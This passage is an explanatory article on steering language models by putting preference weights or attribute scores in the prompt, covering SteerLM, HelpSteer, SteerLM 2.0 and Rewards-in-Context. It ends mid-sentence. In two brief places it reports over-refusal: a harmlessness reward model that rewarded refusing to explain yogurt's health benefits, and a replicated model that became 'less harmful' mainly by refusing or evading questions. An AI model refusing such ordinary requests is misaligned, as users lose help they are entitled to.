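# Fine-tuning language models on prompts that state preference weights

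## What it means to put preference weights in a prompt

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Developers adapt such a model to a purpose by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Ordinary fine-tuning sets one balance of qualities, such as detail, caution and humour, for all users. Several research groups have tried to let users adjust this balance. During training, they add preference weights to each prompt, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for humour, so that a user can later change the weights and get a different kind of answer from the same model.

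The obvious alternative is to train a separate model for each blend of preferences, and the computing time this takes explains much of the interest in prompts that state weights. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, counted 1,477 GPU hours to train five separate models with reinforcement learning, each for a different trade-off between two qualities. Their single adjustable model took between 54 and 153 hours. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, used about 102 hours for eleven separate models and 20 for an adjustable model of the same design as Yang's. The gap widens with each added quality because there are more blends to cover. If weights vary in steps of a tenth, two qualities give 11 blends and three give 66, and each blend needs a model that must be stored as well as trained.

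The numbers in the prompt can be weights or target scores. A *weight* gives the relative importance of a quality, so 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on humour means that helpfulness counts four times as much as humour. A *target score* is the amount of a quality requested, such as 8 out of 10 for helpfulness on the scorer's scale. The model's output may not match the weights or target scores in the prompt.

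### Scores, weights and the Pareto front

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from pairs of a prompt x and a response y, where y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. For each pair the training procedure computes a loss,

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)],

and adjusts the model to make the average loss smaller. Since the bracket is just the logarithm of p(y | x), a smaller loss means a higher probability for the given response to the given prompt. The loss has no term for quality. SFT copies what the data contain, good or bad, and any steering has to come from the choice of responses or from what the designer adds to the prompt.

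A second model, called a reward model, takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y) for the response's quality. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses y⁺ and y⁻, of which people preferred y⁺, with the loss −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and developers who combine several reward models commonly rescale the scores first. Reward models can also be wrong. Lee and colleagues describe a harmlessness reward model that rewarded refusals to explain the health benefits of yogurt. Careful researchers therefore also evaluate their results with a held-out reward model, which was not used in training.

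Suppose two reward models have given scores out of 10 to five answers to the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?"

| Answer | Helpfulness | Humour |
|---|---|---|
| A: six careful steps | 8 | 2 |
| B: the main steps and a decent joke | 6 | 5 |
| C: a comic monologue with one tip | 2 | 8 |
| D: a vague, flat reply | 3 | 2 |
| E: two steps inside a funny story | 4 | 6 |

Weights are non-negative and add up to one. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives the weighted sum, a single number for ranking the answers. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, A scores 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, ahead of B at 5.8 and C at 3.2. With equal weights, B wins with 5.5, while A and C each score 5. With a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness, C wins.

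Answer A is more helpful than answer D and no less funny, so A scores higher under any weights that give helpfulness more than zero. In the standard terminology, A *Pareto-dominates* D, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The answers that no other answer dominates form the Pareto front, which here consists of A, B, C and E. Moving along the front to get more of one quality means giving up some of the other. The same definitions apply to a whole model, using its average scores over many prompts.

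Weights cannot express every preference, as answer E shows. No other answer dominates E, but no weights select it because it lies in a dent in the front between B and C. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) notes this general limitation of weighted sums. A user who wants exactly E has to ask for it by target score.

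Helpfulness and humour often conflict in the data that this field uses. Lee and colleagues took an ordinary fine-tuned model's responses to two standard sets of assistant prompts and scored them with one reward model for helpfulness and another for humour. The two reward models gave the higher score to the same response in only 36 per cent of pairs on one set and 38 per cent on the other, whereas unrelated scores would agree in half.

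### A response has scores but no weights

Suppose a designer wants to train a model on conditioned prompts, which are prompts with preference weights added. The training set contains prompts, responses and scores, but no weights, and the scores do not determine which weights a response expresses. A response may be the best answer for a range of weights or for none. In the carpet example, B is best for every helpfulness weight between 0.43 and 0.60, A is best for every weight above that, and D and E are not best for any weight.

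One approach, used by Yang and colleagues, is to write each response's scores into the prompt, train on every response, and convert the user's weights into target scores only when someone uses the model. Every training label is then true, but the designer has to choose the conversion rule, because the data don't determine whether weights of 0.8 and 0.2 should become targets of 8 and 2, or 10 and 4.

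Alternatively, they can draw a weight at random, generate several responses to a prompt, keep the response with the highest weighted sum, and train on it with the weight written in the prompt. The weight then means the same thing in training as in use. However, different weights can select the same response. If the candidates are the five above, helpfulness weights of 0.65 and 1.0 both select A, so the model learns no difference between them from this prompt. And if all the candidates are mediocre, the model trains on a mediocre response.

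One shortcut is to compute the weights from a response's own scores. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) passes the scores through a softmax, a function that converts any list of numbers into positive shares adding up to one, and writes the shares into the prompt. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the weights don't reflect the overall level of quality. With two qualities, a response that scores 9 on both gets the same weights, 0.5 and 0.5, as a response that scores 1 on both.

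Work on simulated robots suggests that the shortcut can do harm. Researchers in that field often use hindsight relabelling. If a robot arm misses the cup and touches the plate, they keep the recording and relabel it as a demonstration of touching the plate. This is valid because the recording does show the arm reaching the plate. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same method on trade-offs, replacing the weights an agent had received with the trade-off it happened to achieve. A hopping robot that falls over after a few steps has achieved some ratio of speed to energy, but hardly anyone would request that ratio. Across 36 combinations of algorithm and task, the relabelling harmed 19 and improved one. A blend of three quarters requested weights and one quarter achieved trade-off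 restored 16 of the 19.

The experiment concerns reinforcement learning with value estimates, so its figures do not carry over to SFT on text. But in SFT too, an achieved trade-off is not evidence of a requested weight. The repair cannot be applied to an ordinary set of scored responses, because nobody requested any weights for them.

### What fine-tuning on scored responses learns

For the designer who writes scores into the prompt, a short calculation gives the result of ideal training. Let s be the list of scores attached to a response. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising the SFT loss reproduces the conditional distribution in the data, p(y | x, s). By the definition of conditional probability,

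p(y | x, s) = p(y | x) × p(s | x, y) / p(s | x).

The denominator does not depend on y, so p(y | x, s) is proportional to p(y | x) × p(s | x, y). The first factor is how often the response occurs in the data regardless of label, and the second is how likely that response is to carry the requested scores. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive this identity for agents that learn actions from recorded rewards, in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) extend it to several targets at once in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*. *BRAIn* (2024) has a language-model version that replaces the score with a yes-or-no judgement of whether the response is good.

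If the reward model always gives the same response the same score, p(s | x, y) is 1 or 0, and the identity implies that the trained model behaves like the source of its data, restricted to responses whose scores match the request. The formula contains no weights and no maximisation, so a request for a helpfulness of 6 yields typical responses with that score. If the data contain no response with the requested scores, the denominator is zero and the identity does not determine what the model will do.

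The practical problem is regions with almost no data. Suppose 1,000 responses are each scored high or low on two qualities, only five are high on both, and training brings the average error down to 0.01 nats. The error for a label is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats, which describes how far the model's distribution over responses is from the correct one. The average weights each label by its share of the data, so the error for one label can be as large as 0.01 divided by its share, which is 2 nats for the label that is high on both qualities.

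| Helpfulness | Humour | Responses | Share | Largest possible error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 400 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| high | low | 350 | 0.350 | 0.029 |
| low | high | 245 | 0.245 | 0.041 |
| high | high | 5 | 0.005 | 2.0 |

An error of 2 nats means that the correct responses get, in geometric mean, about a seventh of the probability they should have. The model could be that wrong about the label "high, high" and still have an excellent training loss. Similarly, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on the lost score that grows as 1/α, where α is the probability of the requested value in the data. Here 1/α is 200 for "high, high" and about 3 for "high, low". These results give upper bounds rather than predictions, but training pressure is in fact weak where the bound is high.

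Five examples are also a poor sample. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 responses give numbered steps with a joke at the end, and four of those 50 are among the five rare responses. By the identity, this style's share rises from 5 per cent without a label to 0.05 × (4/50) / 0.005 = 80 per cent under "high, high". If the reward model had misjudged one of the four and a response in another style had taken its place, the share would be 60 per cent. In the group of 350, replacing one response changes a style's share by at most 0.3 percentage points.

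When Yang and colleagues plotted the scores of a widely used set of assistant dialogues, the points clustered in the centre and thinned out towards the front, where users' requests fall. The hope is that a network will generalise, learning from responses that score seven for helpfulness and others that score seven for humour what a response with both scores would look like. Brandfonbrener and colleagues allow for this when the class of models is small and well structured. In a test with a single reward, Yang and colleagues found that requesting higher scores did produce them, with some potential to go beyond the training range. However, the results may not match the request exactly. When Wachi and colleagues trained control agents on a target for safety cost, the resulting cost was above the target on some tasks, below it on others, and on others above it in one part of the range and below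 it in another.

### Four senses of honouring a weight

"The model follows the weights" can mean at least four things, roughly from weak to strong.

The weakest meaning is direction, where the humour score rises as the weight on humour rises. Rank correlations measure this, with 1 for perfect order and −1 for perfectly reversed order. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed a rank correlation called Kendall's tau for eleven settings of the weights on humour and helpfulness. The Rewards-in-Context method reached 0.78, which corresponds to six of the 55 pairs of settings in the wrong order. It is useful to check each objective separately. De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained an agent to play a version of the computer game Snake. Its return on one objective followed that objective's weight almost perfectly (0.96), while its return on another tended to fall as that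 objective's weight rose (−0.66).

A model's scores can move in the right direction without changing much. A humour score that rises steadily from 3.00 to 3.05 over the whole range of weights has a perfect rank correlation, but no user would notice the difference. A second sense therefore requires spread, the distance between the model's average scores at the extreme weights. Spread close to zero is called collapse, and it means that different weights produce nearly the same responses. The two senses gave different results in the comparison by He and colleagues. Rewarded Soups, a method that averages the parameters of single-objective models, had its settings in perfect order on humour and helpfulness but the smallest average distance between them, 1.01. Rewards-in-Context, with its six misordered pairs, reached 1.26.

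In a third sense, the model should achieve the highest attainable weighted sum at each weight. At least for two objectives, this implies the right direction, so raising the weight on humour never lowers humour relative to helpfulness. This follows because, if the scores at each of two weight settings are optimal for that setting, neither pair of scores can give a higher weighted sum under the other setting's weights. It does not imply spread, because when one response is best on both objectives, the optimal model gives that response at every weight. Lee and colleagues found a case close to this in summarisation, with two reward models that barely conflicted. Their adjustable model produced nearly identical summaries at every weight, and even separately trained models differed only slightly. A narrow spread can therefore result from the objectives rather than from a fault in the model.

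In the most demanding sense, a small change in the weights should have a small effect on the output and a large change a large one. Later work calls this calibration. It can conflict with maximizing the weighted sum. For example, if helpfulness and humour scores must add up to 10, then at weights of 0.6 and 0.4 the pair (6, 4) has a weighted sum of 5.2 and the pair (10, 0) has 6. The optimum is to drop humour entirely, and it stays there until the weights cross at 0.5, when it switches to dropping helpfulness entirely. Similarly, in a toy task where a fisherman either fishes or gathers wood, He and colleagues found that agents trained on the weighted sum tended to let one activity crowd out the other.

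Their remedy is to penalise the squared distance between the vector of average scores and the vector of weights. This makes the response proportionate, but it also turns the weights into target scores, so with a weight of 0.3, any score above 0.3 is penalised as an error. Only evidence about users can show whether this is what they mean by "30 per cent humour".

### Why a good front does not show that weights were followed

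Much of the literature relies on hypervolume instead of reporting any of these four properties directly. With two objectives, hypervolume is the total area, counting overlaps once, of the rectangles between each of the model's average score pairs and a reference point that is worse than every result. With more objectives, the area becomes a volume. For example, if a model's averages at three weight settings are (8, 2), (6, 5) and (2, 8), and the reference point is (0, 0), the rectangles cover 16 + 20 + 4 = 40 units. A larger hypervolume means that the results reach further out, cover more of the front, or both.

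This calculation does not use the weights. If the labels were swapped, so that the request for helpfulness yielded comedy and the request for comedy yielded six careful steps, the hypervolume would still be 40. A model that ignores its weights and always averages (7, 7) has a higher hypervolume, 49. The ranking also depends on the reference point. Measured from (−10, −10), the three-point model has the larger hypervolume, 300 to 289.

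de las Heras Molins and colleagues produced the real equivalent with game-playing agents. In a multiplayer battle game, an ordinary agent with no preference input scored a hypervolume of 1.33, and the only agent that responded to weights scored 0.37. That agent was a partial success at best, with rank correlations of 0.52, 0.74 and 0.06 on its three objectives, but the hypervolume ranked it far below one that could not respond at all. In Tetris the order was reversed, so the measure is not even wrong in a consistent direction.

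Expected utility, which is often reported alongside hypervolume, does use weights, but in its usual form it takes the best point in the model's whole set for each weight, whether or not the model gives that point when asked. Even compared with this generous measure, hypervolume can misrepresent the size of an improvement. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* makes this criticism in general terms, and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives a water-management example in which a new set of solutions almost doubled expected utility while hypervolume rose by 30 per cent.

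A stricter check is the average weighted sum that the model achieves at the weights in its prompt. Lee and colleagues report this alongside hypervolume. On their summarisation task, Panacea, a method that feeds the weights into the model's parameters, had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods compared but the highest average weighted sum.

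## SteerLM: listing attributes and their levels in the prompt

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA trained a general-purpose assistant on prompts that list several qualities of an answer, each with a number from 0 to 9. *SteerLM* calls these objectives attributes. The numbers are target scores, or levels, and the prompt contains no weights. The method needs only supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers presented it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model generates responses during training and learns to raise the scores that a reward model gives them.

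### From human ratings to a line of text

The ratings came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. Each response has 13 labels between 0 and 1. Dong and colleagues kept seven of them, rescaled them to whole numbers from 0 to 9, and wrote them out as a line of text. A helpful and mildly funny answer might carry this line:

`quality:7,toxicity:1,humor:3,creativity:2,violence:0,helpfulness:8,not_appropriate:0`

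They left out labels such as hate speech, which they would always want at zero.

The first step was to train an attribute prediction model, which reads a prompt and a response and produces this line. It takes the place of seven reward models. It is a language model that writes the line token by token, so each predicted level depends on the levels before it.

In the second step, the predictor labelled the training data. This allowed the data to include 348,600 conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, which has no attribute ratings. The predictor's labels also replaced the volunteers' ratings on Open Assistant, because some volunteers rated more strictly than others and some had misread the instructions.

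The third step, attribute-conditioned SFT, starts again from the base model. The training text is nearly the same as the predictor's, but the line of attribute values now comes before the response, right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The loss covers only the response. Bad responses stay in the data, preceded by low values.

The fourth step trains the model on its own output. Dong and colleagues collected every combination of levels in the data that had quality at 9, drew combinations at random and sampled responses to prompts that listed them. The predictor then scored each response, and the model trained on the response with the levels the predictor had assigned. If the prompt listed quality 9 but the predictor scored the response at 6, the response became an example of quality 6. This is hindsight relabelling, which is valid for levels because they describe the response.

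### Better answers at a single setting

Most of the original evidence is about answer quality. Dong and colleagues tested their 43-billion-parameter model on the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, which range from general knowledge to coding. They set quality and helpfulness to 9 and every other attribute to 0. GPT-4 scored each answer out of 10 alongside ChatGPT-3.5's answer to the same question. SteerLM's total was 104.2 per cent of ChatGPT's, the highest of the eight systems compared. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF on Open Assistant reached 94.2 per cent. Rankings by twelve human volunteers implied that SteerLM had a 59 per cent win rate against ChatGPT-3.5, but the confidence intervals overlapped. SteerLM's answers were 60 per cent longer than ChatGPT's, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

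The same base model, fine-tuned on Open Assistant without the attribute line, scored 79.7 per cent. Adding the line with the volunteers' ratings raised this to 96.2, by far the largest single gain. Further training on the 3,400 best-rated responses raised it to 98.1, the predictor's labels to 102.7, the additional datasets to 103.7 and the fourth step to 104.2. The line evidently let the model learn from mediocre answers without imitating them when the prompt requested a 9. But all these figures come from prompts with the same attribute values, so they are not evidence that other values work.

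### What happened when one number changed

Dong and colleagues ran one test that measured the effect of changing an attribute's level in the prompt. They took the opening turns of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke an assistant into bad behaviour, and generated responses with toxicity set to each of four levels. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier that was not used in training, scored the responses from 0 to 1.

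| Toxicity requested | Average toxicity score | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | |
| 3 | 0.086 | +0.023 |
| 6 | 0.096 | +0.010 |
| 9 | 0.104 | +0.008 |

Average toxicity rises with each increase in the requested level, by 0.041 in total. More than half of that rise comes from the first step, although all three steps request the same increase. Even at the maximum level, the average is close to the bottom of the classifier's scale. An average could hide a few very toxic responses among many mild ones, and the table has no error bars. The later increases may be smaller because the model was trained on few responses with toxicity 9.

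The evidence on humour comes from two prompts. When asked for a good way to spend a day, the model listed activities at humour levels 0 to 3. At level 6 it added a joke about brushing one's teeth, and at level 9 it answered, "By spending it with you, of course!" When asked to tell a joke, it told one at level 9, but at level 6 and below it replied that it didn't know any jokes.

Dong and colleagues suggest that this could suit a chatbot with a formal persona. The behaviour is expected from training on labelled responses, since a response to "Tell me a joke" with a low humour label is quite likely to be a refusal. But a user who lowers humour from 9 to 6 to get a milder joke gets no joke, so the setting is poorly calibrated, and lowering it has the side effect of making the answer less helpful.

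### HelpSteer: new attributes and a larger model

Later in 2023, the same group collected its own ratings for *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). It had found that models trained on Open Assistant were sometimes inaccurate, incoherent or long-winded, and did poorly on tasks such as summarising a supplied text. About 200 paid annotators rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

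Wang and colleagues used the new ratings to train the predictor, which was now a regression model. It returned a number for each of nine attributes instead of a line of text: the five new ones, plus quality, humour, toxicity and creativity from Open Assistant. The model that users would steer grew to 70 billion parameters and was trained only on relabelled Open Assistant conversations. They dropped the fourth step because it had brought little benefit.

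On MT Bench, where GPT-4 marks the answers to 80 two-part questions out of 10, the SteerLM model scored 7.54. The same model without attribute lines scored 6.29, and the best of three baselines that the group trained with RLHF or on preference pairs scored 7.21. The evaluation again used one setting, with humour, creativity and toxicity at 0 and every other attribute at 4.

Wang and colleagues also varied two attributes and measured the text directly. Raising verbosity lengthened the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters, a factor of 2.7. Raising complexity had a small effect, moving the reading level from 8.5 to 9.1 on a scale of US school grades. The 70-billion-parameter models with and without attribute lines differed by more than that at the standard setting (8.7 against 7.9). The paper reports no measurements of the attributes that were meant to stay fixed, so the longer responses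 may also have been more complex.

Complexity and verbosity were sensible choices because the other attributes hardly vary independently. In the annotators' ratings, correctness had a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness, compared with 0.24 for complexity and 0.26 for verbosity. A prompt that requests helpfulness 4 and correctness 0 therefore describes a response that almost never occurs in the data, and listing nine attributes gives a designer far fewer than nine independent controls.

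The toxicity figures do not support the claim in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (January 2026), a paper on controlling two qualities at once, that SteerLM has "excellent calibration". The published results for complexity and verbosity give only the two ends of each range, so readers cannot judge the steps between them.

### A level does not state a priority

Suppose a user requests humour 4 and helpfulness 2 on HelpSteer's scale, and the model can manage only two answers. One has humour 4 and helpfulness 0, and the other has 2 for both. Each misses one request by two points, so the requested levels give no basis for choosing between them. Weights would. With 0.6 on humour and 0.4 on helpfulness, the first answer has a weighted sum of 2.4 and the second 2.0, and swapping the weights reverses the order. A user may well write 2 for helpfulness because that is the least they will accept,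 so levels of 4 and 2 don't imply that humour matters twice as much.

The model still produces a response. In the ideal case from the previous section, the kind of response depends on how common each kind is in the data and how likely the predictor is to give it the requested label, neither of which reflects the user's priorities.

Levels and weights can also favour different answers when no attribute has to be traded for another. An answer with humour 4 and helpfulness 4 scores higher than one with humour 4 and helpfulness 2 under any weights that give helpfulness more than zero. But if the prompt requests humour 4 and helpfulness 2, the first answer misses the requested helpfulness by two points. Levels are therefore better than weights for attributes such as verbosity, where more is not always better, but awkward for helpfulness, since few people want only a moderate amount of it.

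The meaning of a level also depends on the raters and the responses they rated. Responses in the successor dataset, released with *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), averaged 1,493 characters, up from 497, yet the average verbosity rating rose only from 1.5 to 2.0. The standard setting of 4 for verbosity and complexity no longer gave the best answers, so Wang, Dong and colleagues lowered both to 2.

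### The original training does not enforce the levels

HelpSteer2 has 21,362 rated responses, each rated by at least three annotators. Its main purpose was to train better predictors. A 340-billion-parameter predictor trained on it picked the better of two responses 92.0 per cent of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the highest score at the time. Such a predictor learns ratings on a fixed scale, unlike the preference-trained reward models described earlier, whose zero point can shift from one prompt to the next. A system that requests levels needs a fixed scale because "helpfulness 3" has to mean the same for every prompt.

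In the paper's section on SteerLM, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the original method does not explicitly enforce the attribute values in the prompt. Yi Dong and Zhilin Wang are the first two authors on both this paper and the 2023 SteerLM paper, so they are assessing their own method.

The reason is that the loss in attribute-conditioned SFT only raises the probability of an existing response after that response's own label. The model never generates a response to a requested level, has it scored and is corrected for missing that level. The fourth step comes close, but it changes the label to fit the response. This would not matter with unlimited data, but with real data it leaves large errors on rare combinations, as calculated in the previous section.

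### SteerLM 2.0: correcting the model on its own samples

The repair, SteerLM 2.0, starts by writing down the distribution that the model should have learned. For a prompt x, requested attribute levels a and a response y, Bayes' rule gives

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) × P(y | x).

This formula is the identity from the previous section, now used as an explicit training target. The first factor comes from the predictor, and the second comes from an ordinary model fine-tuned without attribute lines. The predictor returns a single number per attribute, but the formula requires a probability for each level. Wang and colleagues therefore rescale the predicted score to r, between 0 and 1, and use a beta distribution with parameters 24r and 24(1 − r), where 24 was chosen to match the training data. The probability of each level is the area under the density curve over that level's interval. For a predicted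 score of 2 out of 4, the distribution is centered on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the original scale.

The original SteerLM model, Q′, then generates ten responses to each prompt with the requested levels in place. Each sample yᵢ gets two numbers,

wᵢ = P(a | x, yᵢ) × P(yᵢ | x) / Q′(yᵢ | a, x) and bᵢ = Q(yᵢ | a, x) / Q′(yᵢ | a, x),

where Q is the model in training, which begins as a copy of Q′. Dividing by Q′ corrects for the fact that Q′ chose the samples. After rescaling so that each set adds up to one, w′ is the share of probability that a sample ought to have among the ten, and b′ is the share it has now. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, the sum of w′ᵢ log(w′ᵢ / b′ᵢ). In practice, each update pushes a sample's log probability up or down in proportion to w′ − b′.

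For a small example, take four samples instead of ten, and assume that the ordinary model and Q′ agree about how probable they are.

| Sample | Probability of the requested levels | w′ | b′ at the start | Push (w′ − b′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.25 | +0.35 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The update makes samples 3 and 4, which miss the request, less likely. Plain SFT has no term that does this. However, the update depends only on the relative sizes of the four probabilities. Making them all a hundred times smaller would leave it unchanged, so when every sample misses badly, the model still learns to prefer the least bad one. The formula also doesn't account for a user's priorities between attributes, so SteerLM 2.0 still has the problem of the two imperfect answers.

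Wang and colleagues ran two rounds of this on 20,000 prompts with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They compared it with the original SteerLM and with ordinary SFT on the same conversations. They used MT Bench, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model chooses true answers over false ones, and AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard, which use an AI judge to calculate win rates.

| Training | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
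|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, first round | 8.24 | 0.591 | 31.1 | 38.8 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0's 8.28 was the best MT Bench score in the paper, ahead of Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct at 8.16. But Wang and colleagues used MT Bench to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep, which biases those scores upward. On the other three tests, SteerLM 2.0 did worse than ordinary SFT. The difference on Arena Hard is well within the margin of error, but the drop of 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the second round is about twice the standard error of either score.

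A larger gap is that the table does not measure how closely responses match the requested levels, which SteerLM 2.0 was meant to improve. Wang and colleagues note that in theory the training should cover many combinations of levels. They used only one, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and complexity and verbosity at 2, because they wanted good answers. The method is well motivated, but they did not report how closely its responses matched even those levels, or what happened at any others.

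### A replication with digits instead of words

An outside group had less success with the original idea. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) tested whether verbal labels work better than numbers. They had GPT-3.5 sort a small model's responses into four classes, such as "Harmless and very helpful". They then trained one version of the model with these phrases in the prompt and another, which they called SteerLM, with numerical equivalents such as "harmful:0,helpful:2".

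The version with phrases produced more responses in the best class over 20 rounds of training. The version with numbers did not improve on its starting point in either of the two helpful classes. It became less harmful mainly because it refused questions or answered something else. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is to a reference model, also became very large. High perplexity alone is weak evidence of bad text, since the human-preferred responses in the dataset had a perplexity of about 190. But the published sample is clearly incoherent, with the model replying to a question about a prank with a shampoo bottle that "your sister is not actually a person who is living in the world".

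Unlike NVIDIA's procedure, this one had no trained attribute predictor and used only four combinations of two attributes. The model had 2.8 billion parameters, while NVIDIA's had 8 to 70 billion. Most importantly, NVIDIA trained once on a large body of existing responses, with at most one round on the model's own samples, whereas Abadal Lloret and colleagues repeated the cycle of sampling and training 20 times. Errors can build up in such a loop. The version with phrases went through the same loop without breaking down, so the numbers do seem to have been at a disadvantage, perhaps because a small model already partly understands "very helpful" but has to learn "helpful:2" from scratch. The experiment gives reason for caution about numerical labels in repeated self-training, but little evidence about SteerLM as NVIDIA ran it.

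### Where the method stands now

SteerLM was once a standard option in NVIDIA's software. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), the paper on the company's training toolkit, lists it among the main methods, alongside RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. NVIDIA stopped actively maintaining the toolkit on 15 May 2025 and directed users to its successor, NeMo RL. The methods NeMo RL supports, listed in NVIDIA's *Algorithms*, include reinforcement learning, distillation, ordinary SFT, DPO and reward models, but not SteerLM. Researchers still use SteerLM as a baseline. Most recently, in November 2026, Castillo, Liu and colleagues found in *Steerable by Design* that a SteerLM-style list steered a small model less strongly than a plain instruction.

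The attribute predictor stayed in use longer than the prompts it was built for. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a HelpSteer2 predictor that served as the reward model for NVIDIA's largest model of the time, with its attribute scores combined into one reward by a weighted sum. For their own DPO and reinforcement learning experiments, Wang and colleagues used weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence, because these values best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench. The developers fixed the weights before training, and users could not change them.

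## Rewards-in-Context: training on several reward scores at once

Yang and colleagues presented Rewards-in-Context at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They wanted a single model that could reach many points on the Pareto front between conflicting objectives. They used the same kind of prompt as SteerLM, whose developers mainly wanted one good assistant and tested most attributes at a single setting. The numbers in Rewards-in-Context prompts are target scores, which a fixed formula calculates from the user's weights.

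*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes conditional alignment, a method for training on one objective. A reward model scores existing responses, the developers shift the scores to average zero, and the language model trains on the responses with their scores. Yang and colleagues extended this to several scores at once and added a second stage of training on the model's own responses.

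### How a scored response becomes a training example

The first stage, which Yang and colleagues call offline training, uses only responses that are already in the dataset. One reward model per objective scores every response. Because reward models use different scales, the researchers subtract each objective's average over the dataset and divide by its standard deviation,

zᵢ = (rᵢ(x, y) − mᵢ) / sᵢ,

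so that every objective has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They round the results to one decimal place and add them to the end of the prompt, each after a short marker that identifies the objective.

Take the carpet question from the opening section, and suppose that helpfulness scores in the dataset average 5 with a standard deviation of 2.3, while humour scores average 3.2 with a standard deviation of 1.8. Answer A, the six careful steps, had scores of 8 and 2. These become 1.3 and −0.7, and the training prompt, with plain words in place of the markers, reads:

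`How do I get red wine out of a carpet? helpful score 1.3 humour score -0.7`

Answer A follows, unchanged. The vague answer D also stays in the training set, after a prompt that ends in −0.9 and −0.7. Training uses the usual SFT loss, and an extra objective requires only one more round of scoring and a few more tokens per prompt.

The scale is also finer than SteerLM's, with 81 possible values (−4 to 4 in steps of 0.1) instead of ten. Yang and colleagues argue that having only a few discrete levels may make it harder for a model to extrapolate to scores above those in its data. However, two objectives now have 6,561 possible combinations, many of which never occur in the training data. The model has to learn from the digits that 1.3 and 1.4 are nearly the same request.

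### Generating examples near the front

The second stage addresses the shortage of training responses near the front. Yang and colleagues call it online training, because the model produces new data as training goes on. They draw 20,000 prompts from the training set and request the maximum score on every objective except one, with a random target for the other. With two objectives, a request might be 4.0 for helpfulness and 0.9 for humour. To set the maximum, they draw 50,000 random numbers from a normal distribution and take the largest, usually about 4. They don't use the highest score in the dataset because a few outliers could then set the range.

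The model responds to each request, and the reward models score the responses. If the response to the request above scores 1.8 and 0.6, it enters the training data with those scores as its labels. SteerLM's fourth step also used this hindsight relabelling, but Dong and colleagues requested combinations of scores that occurred in the data, while Yang and colleagues request combinations that hardly ever occur. They do this to collect more correctly labelled examples in the range of scores where there are few. The model receives no penalty for missing the request.

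Yang and colleagues then filter out the weaker responses, a step they call multi-objective rejection sampling. They set a threshold for each objective at the 0.7 quantile, the value that 70 per cent of scores fall below, and drop a response only if all its scores are at or below their thresholds. They add half as many original responses as generated ones, filtered in the same way, and train for another 4,000 steps, compared with 20,000 in the offline stage. They run this cycle at most twice.

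The filter only loosely selects responses near the front. For normally distributed scores the threshold is about 0.52, so the filter keeps a response with scores of 0.6 and −3.0 but removes one with 0.5 on both. If the two scores are exact opposites, every response is on the front, and the filter would discard the middle 40 per cent, which are the balanced ones. If scores are independent, it removes 49 per cent of responses with two objectives but only 34 per cent with three. The choice of filter seems to matter little in practice, since Yang and colleagues found that the filter only slightly improved online training.

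### Rewarded Soups: averaging the parameters instead

Yang and colleagues compared their method mainly with two reinforcement learning methods. The more direct one trains a separate model for each setting of the weights. Each model learns to maximise the weighted sum of the scores, minus a penalty for drifting from an ordinary fine-tuned model.

Rewarded Soups needs only one model per objective. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start every model from the same network and train each on a different reward. To serve a particular user, they average the models parameter by parameter:

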